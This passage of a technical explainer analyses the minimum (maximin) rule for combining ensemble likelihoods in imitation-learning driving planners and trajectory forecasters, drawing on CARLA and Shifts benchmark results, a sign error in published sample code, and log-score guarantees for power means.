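Shrinking the set also puts the guarantee at risk. Choi and Li prove that a policy's true expected value is at least its worst-case value with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that at least one site's set has lost its true type. This chance grows with the number of sites, and reaches about 11% if each of the 12 sets has an independent 1% chance of losing its true type. The planner never restores a type it has removed. If it settles on the wrong type, the worst case over the one remaining model is that model's prediction, and planning for it gives no protection against the actual threat.

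## Robust Imitative Planning: the minimum rule in simulated driving

Robust Imitative Planning, or RIP, applies the maximin rule to an ensemble of driving models. Filos and colleagues tested the rule on recorded traffic and in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They also tested the geometric mean, so the minimum can be compared with averaging.

### From recordings to an ensemble

The training data pair each scene x with the plan y that an expert drove in it. In the simulator, the expert is CARLA's autopilot, a program that follows hand-written rules. The model is a recurrent neural network, which works through a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory of it. At each step, it returns the mean μ and covariance Σ of a normal distribution over the next position, given the scene and the positions so far. A plan's likelihood is again the product of the densities, one for each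 of its T positions:

```
q(y | x) = N(s₁; μ₁, Σ₁) × N(s₂; μ₂, Σ₂) × ... × N(s_T; μ_T, Σ_T)
```

A model of this kind, in which each position depends on the earlier ones, is called autoregressive. The normalizing flow that Rhinehart and colleagues used is closely related, since it also gives a normal distribution at each step, given the earlier positions. The mean of that distribution is the position the car would reach if it kept its present velocity, plus a correction from the network.

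A normal distribution has only one peak, but a sequence of them can produce several likely plans. At a junction, a slight drift to the left or right in the early positions can move all the later means in the same direction.

Each model in the ensemble starts from different random parameters and trains on its own bootstrap sample, a set of recordings drawn at random with replacement. A bootstrap sample as large as the original dataset leaves out about 37% of the recordings and repeats others, so the models learn from somewhat different data.

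The ensemble roughly approximates the Bayesian posterior, which weights all possible parameter settings by their probability given the data. RIP's formal definition takes the minimum over every setting with non-zero probability. For a neural network, that could include settings that give every sensible plan a likelihood near zero, which would make the exact rule useless. Filos and colleagues suggest CVaR for such cases. Taking the minimum over a handful of models avoids this problem, but it makes the planner's caution depend on how many models the designer trains.

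### The objective and the goal term

The planner looks for the plan

```
y* = arg max over y of [ min over k of log q_k(y | x)  +  log p(G | y) ]
```

where G is the goal, a position that a navigation system supplies. The goal term is the logarithm of a normal density centred on that position with standard deviation ε. Apart from a constant, it equals −d²/(2ε²), where d is the distance between the end of the plan and the goal.

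The choice of ε determines how much weight the goal gets relative to the models. If ε is one metre, ending two metres from the goal lowers a plan's log-likelihood by 2, so the plan can beat one that ends exactly at the goal only if its lowest density across the models is more than 7.4 times as high. If ε is five metres, the same miss lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.08. A small ε can therefore lead the planner to choose a plan to which one of the models assigns a very low density.

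Rhinehart and colleagues also let a designer add penalties at this point, such as one for driving over potholes that never appeared in the training data. These penalties can supply information about harm that a likelihood lacks.

### Searching for the best plan

The planner starts from a random plan and repeatedly shifts all its positions slightly in the direction that raises the score. This direction is the gradient. For the minimum rule, the gradient of the likelihood part is

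```
gradient of [ min over k of log q_k(y) ]  =  gradient of log q_j(y)
```

where j is the model that currently gives the plan its lowest likelihood. The other models have no influence on that step. As the plan improves under model j, another model may become the lowest, and the search then follows that one.

Suppose three models predict the car's sideways position, each with a standard deviation of one metre. Models 1 and 2 centre on 0 metres and model 3 on 4 metres. A search that starts at 0 uses the gradient of model 3, whose density is lowest there, and moves towards 4 metres. Beyond 2 metres, models 1 and 2 have the lowest density and their gradient moves the search back, so it settles at 2 metres, where all three densities are equal. A search using the geometric mean follows all three gradients at every step and settles at 1.33 metres, the average of the three centres. Under the minimum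 rule, the two models that agree have no more influence than the one that disagrees with them.

Suppose there is a post at 2 metres, and models 1 and 2 have learned to pass it on one side and model 3 on the other. The minimum rule picks a route straight into the post, and the geometric mean picks one too close for an ordinary car to miss it. Combining the scores before choosing a route doesn't help, because each model's log-density is 2 units below its peak at the post but 8 units below on the route learned by the other side. A model that had learned both routes, with little density between them, would rule out the route into the post. The minimum rule therefore protects against a bad compromise only if at least one model has learned that the compromise is bad.

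Gradient search is slow, so Filos and colleagues also tried scoring a fixed library of 64 plans. They built the library by grouping the expert's training plans into 64 clusters and keeping the centre of each. Scoring these plans was about 20 times faster than gradient search and worked no worse in familiar scenes, but noticeably worse in novel ones. A likely reason is that the plans all came from the training town, which has no roundabouts, so few would fit a roundabout's curve. They used gradient search for the main driving experiments.

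### Errors on recorded traffic

Filos and colleagues introduce the method with an example in which the minimum and averaging select the same plan. The three models assign the first plan likelihoods of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the second 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, and the third, which is the safe one, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. The third plan has the highest minimum (0.3), arithmetic mean (0.40) and geometric mean (0.38). The example supports using an ensemble, but experiments have to show whether taking the minimum adds anything over averaging.

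The first experiment used nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. Each method proposed a plan for the next few seconds, and its error was the distance from the path the driver actually took. Filos and colleagues included a best-case rule, which scores each plan by its highest likelihood in the ensemble. The table gives errors in metres for the case where each method commits to one plan:

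| Method | Boston, average along the path | Boston, final position | Singapore, final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 3.64 | 8.22 | 8.91 |
| Best case | 3.53 | 7.92 | 8.39 |
| Geometric mean | 3.39 | 7.62 | 8.19 |
| Minimum | 3.29 | 7.45 | 8.09 |

The errors fall steadily from the most optimistic rule to the most pessimistic. With 2,073 scenes in Boston and 1,189 in Singapore, the minimum and the geometric mean differ by about two standard errors or slightly more. These differences are small, at 3% for the average error in Boston. Even the best-case rule had lower errors than the single model, so part of the improvement comes from using several models.

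These results provide little evidence about distribution shift, because Filos and colleagues used the data splits of an existing competition and could not make the test scenes unfamiliar. A small distance from the recorded path also doesn't imply good driving. If a driver could equally well have passed a parked car early or late, a planner that chose the other option gets a large error even though its plan is sound. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, go further and call forecasting the car's path and planning its movements "fundamentally misaligned" tasks. The minimum rule may have an advantage in forecasting simply because it tends to choose a path between the models' predictions, and such a path is seldom very far from the true one.

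### Driving on unfamiliar roads

Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks in the CARLA simulator. All the planners learned from drives in one town, Town01, and then had to handle hills, roundabouts, a busy town and turns that are not right angles. Earlier imitation planners trained in Town01 had scored almost 100% in a second town, Town02, but it had no such roads.

A run succeeds if the car reaches its destination without breaking a traffic rule or having an accident. The four tasks contain 27 routes, and each planner drove every route ten times from varied starting conditions. The success rates, in per cent, were:

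| Task | Runs | Single model | Best case | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal turns | 70 | 74.3 ± 11.3 | 68.6 ± 9.0 | 84.3 ± 14.2 | 87.1 ± 14.2 |
| Hills | 40 | 70.0 ± 10.5 | 75.0 ± 0.0 | 97.5 ± 7.9 | 87.5 ± 13.2 |
| Roundabouts | 50 | 20.0 ± 9.4 | 6.0 ± 9.7 | 38.0 ± 6.3 | 42.0 ± 6.3 |
| Busy town | 110 | 47.1 ± 14.5 | 50.9 ± 20.6 | 64.5 ± 23.3 | 62.7 ± 5.2 |
| All runs (calculated from the rows above) | 270 | 53 | 51 | 70 | 69 |

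Filos and colleagues do not report the totals in the last row. They correspond to 186 successes for the minimum, 188 for the geometric mean, about 142 for the single model and 137 for the best case.

The paper labels the ± figures as standard errors, but they match the standard deviations across the ten trials. On the hills, the geometric mean's 97.5% is 39 successes in 40 runs. Each trial covers four routes, so nine trials must have been perfect and one had a single failure. The standard deviation of those ten results is 7.9 points, the same as the printed figure. The standard errors of the means would then be about a third of the printed figures. With those standard errors, the two-run difference between the minimum and the geometric mean has a standard error of about ten runs, so the results don't favor either. Both lead the single model by more than 40 runs, about four to six times the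 standard error of that difference.

The same arithmetic shows that the roundabout result is weak evidence of a difference between the two rules. Each rule completed two of the five routes in nine of its ten trials. In their remaining trials, the minimum completed three routes and the geometric mean completed one. Repeated runs on a route often end the same way, so 270 runs provide much less evidence than 270 different routes would. The trials also vary only the starting conditions. The rules might rank differently with a new ensemble trained from other random seeds, and the reported errors don't include that variation.

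Filos and colleagues also counted infractions, meaning accidents and broken traffic rules, per kilometre:

| Task | Single model | Best case | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal turns | 5.6 | 7.9 | 7.9 ± 5.7 | 4.9 ± 3.6 |
| Hills | 6.9 | 5.5 | 0.3 ± 0.5 | 1.8 ± 1.7 |
| Roundabouts | 6.2 | 6.8 | 5.5 ± 5.6 | 4.3 ± 1.9 |
| Busy town | 8.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 ± 4.0 | 3.2 ± 2.0 |

The minimum had fewer infractions than the geometric mean on three of the four tasks. This is the benchmark's best evidence that the extra caution helps, but it is weak. If these ± figures are also standard deviations over ten trials, none of the three differences reaches two standard errors, while the difference on the hills, which favours the geometric mean, is close to three. On the two tasks where the comparison is clearest, the minimum's lower rates did not come from the car standing still. On the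 abnormal turns, the car drove an average of 102 metres under both rules, and in the busy town it drove 167 metres under the minimum and 170 under the geometric mean.

One competitor outside the ensemble, the teacher from Learning by Cheating, did slightly better in the busy town, succeeding in 65.5% of runs. It can read the simulator's true state instead of relying on sensors, but it succeeded in 5% or less of runs on each of the other tasks. On the abnormal turns it had only 3.7 infractions per kilometre, fewer than the minimum rule, but it completed under 3% of the runs, so a low infraction rate alone is a poor measure of driving.

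The best-case rule serves as a control because it uses several models, as the minimum and the geometric mean do, but it did no better overall than a single model. The improvement on unfamiliar roads must therefore come from how the planner combines the scores. Under both the minimum and the geometric mean, one very low density can rule out a plan, and the CARNOVEL results support that shared feature more than they support the minimum in particular.

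### Five rules in an earlier experiment

The arithmetic mean is missing from CARNOVEL, but Tigas, Filos and colleagues included it in an earlier workshop paper, *Robust Imitative Planning* (2019). They compared five ways of combining an ensemble's scores, all members of the power-mean family, after training on about 64,000 scenes from Town 1 of CARLA. For each recorded scene, the planner chose a plan aimed at the place where the autopilot had ended up, but it did not drive the car. They used a map of the scene to measure how often the chosen plan left the road.

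The percentages of plans that left the road were:

| Rule | Order r | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 | Town 4 | Town 5 | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | none | 10.6 | 11.7 | 16.5 | 1.2 | 14.9 | 68.0 |
| Best case | +∞ | 10.0 | 10.9 | 16.6 | 1.0 | 11.6 | 65.7 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 1.1 | 11.5 | 65.9 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 12.0 | 0.5 | 6.8 | 32.1 |
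| Harmonic mean | −1 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 15.1 | 0.9 | 11.8 | 31.4 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 9.1 | 9.9 | 15.6 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 32.0 |

On roundabouts, the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum all cut the failure rate by about half. The geometric mean did best in all five towns, and in Town 5 the minimum did slightly worse than the best-case rule. The published table repeats each percentage as its own margin of error, so the size of the noise is unknown, but the geometric mean's lead was consistent across the towns. In this experiment, the minimum's extra caution didn't improve results on the roundabouts, which were the strangest roads, and made them worse in the more ordinary towns.

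The arithmetic mean performed almost exactly like the best case, and the harmonic mean almost exactly like the minimum. The size of the log-likelihoods explains this. A plan that is one standard deviation away from a model's prediction in both coordinates at each of 40 positions has a log-likelihood 40 units below the peak. With K models, the log of the arithmetic mean is at most log K below the log of the highest density, and the log of the harmonic mean is at most log K above the log of the lowest. For four models, log K is only 1.4, which can seldom change the choice of plan when the models' scores for a plan differ by tens of units.

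In the delivery van example, the densities were close enough for orders between 0 and −1 to behave differently. For long plans, an order of −1 is already nearly as pessimistic as the minimum, so a compromise between the geometric mean and the minimum needs an order much closer to zero. The adversary's penalty λ for changing the weights would then have to be in the tens.

Tigas and colleagues call the geometric mean "Bayes' optimal", but the usual Bayesian average is the arithmetic mean, which failed about twice as often as the geometric mean on the roundabouts. The good results for averaging in this line of work come from the geometric mean.

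### The sign error in the printed code

The blog post in which Filos and colleagues explain their method includes a short program for it. The program adds each model's log-likelihood to the goal term, puts a minus sign in front of the sum, and combines the results into a loss. It then changes the plan to make the loss smaller. For the worst-case rule, it takes the minimum of the negated scores. But

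```
min over k of ( −score_k )  =  −( max over k of score_k )
```

so making this loss smaller raises the highest score in the ensemble, which is the best-case rule. The branch labelled "best case" has the opposite error and carries out the worst-case rule. The averaging branch is correct. For the plan to overtake the delivery van, the three negated log-densities are 0.11, 0.22 and 4.61. The worst-case loss should be 4.61, from the model that objects, but the printed branch returns 0.11.

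The program looks like a sketch that nobody ran as printed. One line breaks off in a way that Python does not accept, and the code never computes gradients with respect to the plan, so the optimizer could not change it. Even with both faults fixed, 20 steps at the printed step size would move each coordinate only about 0.02 from its random starting point.

A sign error in a blog post does not show that the experiments had the same error. If they did, the CARNOVEL rows for the minimum and the best case would be swapped, and the optimistic rule would have succeeded on 42% of roundabout runs, compared with 6% for the pessimistic one. The workshop results are evidence against this, because the best-case rule left the road about twice as often as the minimum on roundabouts. The workshop planner also picked from a fixed library instead of minimising a loss, so an error in the gradient code alone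 would not have affected it.

The documentation for OATomobile, the software the group released, does not settle the matter. Its example loads four models and selects the rule with the setting "WCM", for worst-case model, but the sign is set in the underlying code. Ecosyste.ms' *OATML/oatomobile issues and pull requests* lists 26 entries, and none of the titles mentions a sign error. Several users ask how to run the planner or the benchmark, which suggests that few people have tried to reproduce the results. Anyone who reuses the code can check the sign quickly by scoring one plan on which the models strongly disagree.

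### A warning before the crash

Even the better rules failed on about 30% of the CARNOVEL runs, so a warning of likely failure would be useful. Filos and colleagues use the variance of the chosen plan's log-likelihood across the ensemble as that warning. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and looked at the method's uncertainty four seconds beforehand, an interval they took from research on drivers' reaction times. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning but the single model's low likelihood was not, which fits the earlier evidence that density alone is a poor detector of unfamiliar scenes.

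A usable warning signal also has to avoid too many false alarms. Suppose that one four-second period in a thousand leads to a crash, and that the signal goes off in 90% of these periods and 5% of the others. Only about one alarm in 56 would come before a crash, and an hour of driving would bring about 45 false alarms. Filos and colleagues set the alarm threshold to fix the rate of missed crashes, so the number of false alarms depends on how well the variance separates scenes that lead to a crash from those that don't.

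### Asking an expert when the variance is high

AdaRIP, the adaptive version of Robust Imitative Planning, requests a plan from an expert when its own best plan is too uncertain. At each step, the planner finds its best plan and computes the variance of that plan's log-likelihood across the ensemble. If the variance is below a threshold, the car follows the plan. Otherwise, an expert supplies a plan, the car follows it, and the models train on the new example. In principle, this training reduces epistemic uncertainty in similar scenes, so the car should need the expert less often.

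In the experiments, CARLA's autopilot acted as the expert. On the CARNOVEL tasks where the non-adaptive planner had done worst, the success rate rose with more new demonstrations. But examples from a roundabout would help almost any imitator drive around one, so this does not show that the variance is a good signal for when to request demonstrations. A comparison with requests at random moments would test that. Filos and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs many demonstrations and that training on new scenes can make the models forget old ones.

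The minimum rule can also prevent a request for help when the models disagree about other plans. Behind the delivery van, the minimum-rule planner chooses to wait, and it doesn't ask for help because waiting is the one plan on which the models agree exactly. With a threshold of 1, a planner that used the geometric mean would ask, because it would choose to edge out, which has a variance of 1.2. Waiting is sensible if the van is about to move, but if the van is parked for the day, the car is never told that it may pass. A planner could detect this disagreement by also checking the variance of the plans it rejected.

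### Imitation planners since then

Recent planners mostly deal with unfamiliar roads in ways other than RIP, although the question of how to combine several scorers remains. According to Ecosyste.ms' *OATomobile*, RIP's released code last changed in July 2023, and the documentation still specifies a 2019 version of the simulator.

Some systems add a direct measure of good driving to imitation. Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* describes a system that learned from more than 100,000 miles of human driving and also used reinforcement learning with a simple reward. Waymo argues that imitation includes no explicit measure of what makes driving good, such as avoiding collisions. The reward addresses a weakness that no choice of aggregation operator can remove, since the minimum of several likelihoods still measures how closely a plan resembles human driving. SparseDriveV2 also includes safety and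 traffic rules in its scores. Its very large set of candidates makes the fixed library look more promising than it did with 64 plans.

Other driving systems rely on much larger models, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo, which has 10 billion parameters. It takes in video and the car's recent movements and produces a plan and a written account of its reasoning. Four separately trained copies would need 40 billion parameters and four times the computation for every decision. Filos and colleagues listed the time needed to run several models as an open problem in 2020, when the models were far smaller.

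Ensembles are still used, but they no longer have to duplicate the whole driving model. Jain and colleagues average four path scorers, duplicating only the part of the model that rates candidate paths.

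## A cautious score tested on recorded traffic

The CARNOVEL tasks tested the minimum rule on only 27 simulated routes. A year later, in *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) adapted Robust Imitative Planning to a very large collection of real traffic. They mention the minimum as an option but report results for two other rules. One scores a trajectory by the mean of the models' log-likelihoods, and the other by that mean minus one standard deviation. Subtracting the standard deviation penalises disagreement between the models, and in a small ensemble the result is usually close to the minimum.

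The task also changes from choosing a path for the planner's own car in CARLA to forecasting where other vehicles will go in Shifts. A self-driving car needs these forecasts to avoid planning a path that another car is about to cross.

### Training in Moscow, testing in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor

The Russian company Yandex recorded the 600,000 scenes with its self-driving cars in Moscow, Skolkovo and Innopolis in Russia; Tel Aviv and Modiin in Israel; and Ann Arbor in the United States. Each scene lasts ten seconds. The forecaster receives the first five seconds and a detailed map, and predicts a vehicle's position at 25 moments in the last five seconds.

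The models trained on 388,406 scenes from Moscow in dry weather. The final test has 26,865 ordinary scenes, also from dry days in Moscow, and 9,939 shifted scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, some in rain, sleet or snow. When choosing scenes for the dataset, Yandex favoured those in which its prediction system had made mistakes. The ordinary scenes are therefore harder than typical traffic, which may make them more like the shifted ones.

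### Ranking trajectories without a goal

The original planner searches for a plan that ends near a known destination. Nobody knows another driver's destination, so the Shifts version has no goal term and no search. Instead, it ranks trajectories that the models generate.

Each model generates ten trajectories, and every model scores every trajectory. With five models, this gives 50 trajectories and 250 log-likelihoods. An aggregation operator combines each trajectory's five scores into one, and the forecaster keeps the five trajectories with the highest combined scores. It then converts these scores exponentially into confidences that add up to 1, so a trajectory whose score is 3 units higher gets about 20 times the confidence. Finally, the forecaster applies the same operator to the combined scores of the five trajectories it kept and reverses the sign to get a single uncertainty score for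 the whole forecast.

Malinin and colleagues call the mean minus one standard deviation the "lower quartile", although the lower quartile of a normal distribution is only 0.67 standard deviations below the mean. In the delivery van example, the mean minus one standard deviation is −3.74 for overtaking, −2.36 for edging out and −1.61 for waiting, so waiting scores best, as it does under the minimum.

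### How the minimum depends on the number of models

Suppose that the K scores of a trajectory are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The lowest of them is then, on average,

```
E[min] = μ − c_K σ
```

where c_K depends only on K. It is 0.85 for three models, and a table from the University of Washington gives 1.03 for four, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, use the approximation

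```
c_K ≈ Φ⁻¹( (K − π/8) / (K − π/4 + 1) )
```

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For ensembles of three to ten models, it is within about 0.04 of the exact values. A penalty of one standard deviation is therefore close to the average effect of taking the minimum over four models.

The minimum rule becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble grows, even if the new models give scores no lower on average than the old ones. Suppose that, regardless of ensemble size, one trajectory's scores have a mean of −20 and a standard deviation of 4, and another's have a mean of −23 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With five models, the expected minimum is about −24.7 for both, with the first very slightly higher. With ten, it is −26.2 for the first and −25.3 for the second, so doubling the ensemble makes the second trajectory the usual choice.

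Adding a score cannot raise the minimum. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) shows that, for K independent scores from any distribution with finite variance, the expected minimum is at most (K − 1)/√(2K − 1) standard deviations below the mean. This limit is 0.89 standard deviations for three models, 1.33 for five and 2.06 for ten.

Subtracting a fixed multiple of the standard deviation avoids this dependence. The designer can add models to estimate the mean and the spread more precisely without making the rule more cautious. But the rule also penalises a plan when some models score it much higher than the others do. Suppose three models score one trajectory at −10, −10 and −4, and all score another at −10.5. Every model gives the first trajectory a higher score, but its mean minus one standard deviation is −10.8, so the rule picks the second. The minimum always ranks one trajectory above another when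 every model scores it higher.

This rule also loses the maximin guarantee. It scores overtaking the van at −3.74, but the plan's log-likelihood under model 3 is −4.61. If model 3 is right, the score overstates how plausible the plan is.

### Measuring forecasts and their uncertainty

The weighted displacement error is the average distance in metres between the predicted and actual positions, with each of the five trajectories weighted by its confidence. This measure can reward a bad forecast. Suppose a car is equally likely to end up about ten metres to the left or ten metres to the right. A forecaster that predicts both has an average error of about 10.4 metres, because one of its predictions is always about 20 metres off. A forecaster that predicts the point in the middle, where the car will not go, has an error of about 10 metres.

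The corrected negative log-likelihood fixes this. It places a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one metre around each predicted position, combines the five trajectories weighted by confidence, and takes the negative logarithm of the density at the true path. A constant is then subtracted so that a perfect forecast scores zero. In an example like the one above, Malinin and colleagues get a score of about 1 for predicting both sides and about 51 for predicting the middle. If a single trajectory has all the confidence, the score is half the sum of the squared distances between the predicted and true positions, so a few very bad forecasts can dominate the average.

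The error-retention curve tests whether the forecaster's uncertainty is highest where its errors are largest. It shows how the average error over all the forecasts falls as they are replaced with the true paths one at a time, starting with the most uncertain. If the uncertainty scores are informative, the error falls quickly and the area under the curve is small, while useless scores give a straight line and an area of half the initial average error. More accurate forecasts also reduce the area, so it depends on both the accuracy of the forecasts and how well the uncertainty scores rank their errors.

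### A small gain in knowing which forecasts are wrong

The simpler kind of forecaster uses behavioural cloning, which trains a network to reproduce recorded movements directly. The table compares the two rules on ensembles of these forecasters. "Cautious" means the mean minus one standard deviation. Lower values are better throughout. The areas use the corrected log-likelihood as the error.

| Models | Scenes | Displacement error, mean | Displacement error, cautious | Corrected log-likelihood, mean | Corrected log-likelihood, cautious | Area, mean | Area, cautious |
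|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Shifted | 1.299 | 1.303 | 95.0 | 93.9 | 16.85 | 15.95 |
| 5 | Ordinary | 1.028 | 1.032 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 9.20 | 9.77 |
| 3 | Shifted | 1.319 | 1.326 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 16.76 | 17.09 |
| 3 | Ordinary | 1.050 | 1.056 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 9.40 | 11.31 |

With five models on shifted scenes, using the cautious score increased the displacement error by 0.4 centimetres, while going from one model to five reduced it by 11 centimetres. The corrected log-likelihood improved by about 1, compared with a difference of 37 between ordinary and shifted scenes.

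The area fell by 5%, a larger percentage drop than in the forecast error, so most of this gain came from better uncertainty scores. The rule's last step may confound this result, because it subtracts the spread across the five remaining trajectories, which is unrelated to disagreement between models. The results for single models suggest that this step has little effect. With only one model there is no disagreement, so only the last step can make the two rules give different results, and their areas on shifted scenes differ by at most 0.06.

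Malinin and colleagues also tested a second kind of forecaster, based on the normalizing flow of Rhinehart and colleagues. They tested both kinds with and without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of each network during prediction. With ensembles of three or five models, this gives eight comparisons on shifted scenes. The cautious rule had the smaller area in seven of them. The largest gain was 9%, for five behavioural-cloning models with dropout, but for the flows it was at most about 0.5%. The displacement errors differed by at most eight millimetres in either direction.

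The cautious score therefore seems slightly better at identifying bad forecasts in unfamiliar places, but no better at choosing trajectories. Malinin and colleagues report no margins of error for these figures, and the eight comparisons are not independent because they use the same scenes. On ordinary scenes, caution made the area 6% larger for five behavioural-cloning models without dropout and 20% larger for three. The better rule overall depends on how often the car meets unfamiliar scenes.

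### Uncertainty that does not reveal a new city

The uncertainty scores were almost useless for telling shifted scenes from ordinary ones. ROC-AUC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen shifted scene has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. Without dropout, the forecasters reached between 51% and 53%, whichever rule they used.

Malinin and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty may be high in all of these scenes. If so, a busy junction in Moscow can get a higher uncertainty score than an unfamiliar but quiet street in Ann Arbor.

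The choice of score probably matters too. In the Shifts dataset's weather-forecasting task, measures of disagreement between ten models detected shifted data with a ROC-AUC of 78% to 84%, compared with 66% to 67% for measures of total uncertainty. In the traffic task, the mean rule's uncertainty score does not directly measure disagreement, and the cautious rule adds only a modest penalty for it. The variance that Filos and colleagues used as a crash warning might have detected more of the shifted data.

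Later work shows that the shift can be detected from the traffic data. Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, fitted a density to a single forecaster's internal representation of its training scenes and reached 56.8%. They found that this density predicted forecast errors poorly and that a small network trained to predict those errors was bad at detecting the shift, so detecting a new city and identifying a bad forecast may need separate scores.

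*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) reached 71.0%, also with one forecaster. Its method trains an extra network to predict the second half of a vehicle's observed movement from the first half. In use, both halves are already known, so the error is available immediately. The warning signal is the gradient of this error, which measures how strongly the network's internal values would have to change to fit the scene. The error alone detected almost nothing, at 51%.

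### Similar models and ready-made candidates

Caution probably changed so little partly because the models were too similar. They had the same design and training scenes, and differed only in their random seeds. If the models' scores for a trajectory have a correlation of ρ, the expected gap between the mean and the minimum is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent scores. With five models and a correlation of 0.9, it falls from 1.16 to 0.37 standard deviations. The penalty also cannot change the ranking of two trajectories unless their spreads differ by more than their means do. An and colleagues found a related problem in reinforcement learning, where networks that responded to changes in the same way gave too small a penalty to unfamiliar actions.

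*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compares an ensemble that varies only the random seeds with one that also varies the network design. The mixed ensemble gave better forecasts and better estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Its members also differed in size, so the gain may not come from variety alone.

The source of the candidates probably also matters. Gradient search and a goal term can both lead the planner to unusual plans, including some that a model rates highly by mistake. In Shifts, every candidate is a trajectory that one of the models rated as plausible, and both rules choose from the same kind of pool. A cautious rule has less to correct when the pool contains no extreme candidates.

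The test also has no feedback, so a bad forecast for one scene does not affect the next. In real driving, a car that follows a bad plan can end up in a position that the training data never covered. Small improvements in a driving policy can therefore add up in a way that a test on recorded scenes cannot measure.

### Better forecasters mattered more

Malinin and colleagues' ensembles served as the baseline for a public competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. According to Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge*, 50 participants entered the first phase, and 17 teams and individuals went on to the final one. The competition ranked entries by the area under the error-retention curve for all test scenes, ordinary and shifted. The baseline of five behavioural-cloning models scored 10.57 with the mean and 10.88 with the cautious rule.

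Tseng, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge*, attribute their score of 8.64 mainly to a new network design and a better training objective. The top two entries scored 2.57 and 2.62, and neither used an ensemble. The second-placed entry, which Pustynnikov and Eremeev (2021) describe in *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset*, used a network that represents roads and vehicles as a graph, plus a separate model for the uncertainty. They used only half of the training data and one graphics card.

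Nearly all of their gain came from more accurate forecasts. The corrected log-likelihood fell from 65.2 for the baseline to 15.6, and the area was about a sixth of that error in both cases. A better forecaster changed the score in this competition by about 8, compared with 0.3 for the choice between two aggregation rules.

### When caution means keeping an unlikely forecast

A low score has different consequences in planning and in forecasting. If one model gives a plan a low likelihood, the planner can stay safe by choosing another plan. But if only one model predicts that an oncoming car will turn across the road, dropping that forecast makes the planner less safe.

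Suppose two of three models give the turn a density of 0.001 and the third gives it 0.60, while their densities for going straight are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.20. The minimum is 0.001 for the turn and 0.20 for going straight, which nearly rules out the turn. The arithmetic mean is 0.20 for the turn and 0.40 for going straight, which keeps the turn as a serious possibility. The mean minus one standard deviation of the log-likelihoods has the same weakness as the minimum, because it penalises the turn for the disagreement that should make the car slow down.

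Some recent forecasters keep such minority predictions. *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes two earlier systems that pool all their models' predictions into one mixture, in effect taking the arithmetic mean of the densities. It also describes a third system that combines averaging with majority voting. A planner could use a pooled mixture to predict what other drivers may do and still apply the minimum rule to its own plans.

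## What the minimum does to predictive accuracy

Averaging the models' densities keeps predictions that only a minority of the models make, and it also has an accuracy guarantee. Razafindralambo and colleagues prove that a power mean of any order from 0 (the geometric mean) to 1 (the arithmetic mean) always predicts at least as well as its members do on average. The minimum is the power mean of order minus infinity, so the guarantee does not cover it.

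The log score measures predictive accuracy as the logarithm of the probability or density that a forecast assigned to what happened. A higher score is better.

### The guarantee for orders from 0 to 1

Let q_k(y) be the density that model k gives to an outcome y, and let M_r(y) be the power mean of these K densities. Dividing M_r by its total over all outcomes, Z_r, makes it a proper density. The theorem is that

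```
log M_r(y) − log Z_r  ≥  (1/K) Σ log q_k(y)     for 0 ≤ r ≤ 1 and every y
```

The proof uses the fact that a power mean never falls as its order rises. Since r is at least 0, M_r(y) is at least the geometric mean, whose logarithm is the right-hand side. M_r is also at most the arithmetic mean everywhere, because r is at most 1. The arithmetic mean of densities integrates to 1, so Z_r is at most 1, and subtracting its logarithm cannot lower the left-hand side.

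Below order 0, M_r(y) is lower than the geometric mean wherever the models disagree, so the first half of the proof fails. Z_r is still at most 1, so rescaling helps, but it adds the same amount to the log score of every outcome, while the loss from the lower M_r(y) grows with the disagreement. Above order 1, Z_r exceeds 1 unless the models are identical, so rescaling makes the forecast less accurate at outcomes where they agree.

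### Two classifiers that disagree

Razafindralambo and colleagues give a counterexample with two classifiers and two classes, say "cat" and "dog", in which the minimum scores worse than the classifiers do on average. One classifier gives cat a probability of 0.9 and dog 0.1, and the other gives cat 0.01 and dog 0.99. The lower probabilities are 0.01 for cat and 0.10 for dog, which rescale to 0.091 and 0.909. If the picture shows a cat, the minimum has a log score of −2.40, slightly worse than the classifiers' average log score of −2.36.

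The table extends the example to the other rules and to a picture of a dog. Each gain is the rule's log score minus the classifiers' average.

| Rule | Probability of cat | Gain if it is a cat | Gain if it is a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.455 | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| Geometric mean | 0.232 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Minimum | 0.091 | −0.04 | 1.06 |

The minimum has a tiny loss on the cat and beats both means on the dog. With these two forecasts, it would do worse than the classifiers' average only if more than 96% of such pictures showed cats. The counterexample disproves a guarantee for every outcome, but it doesn't show that the minimum usually predicts badly.

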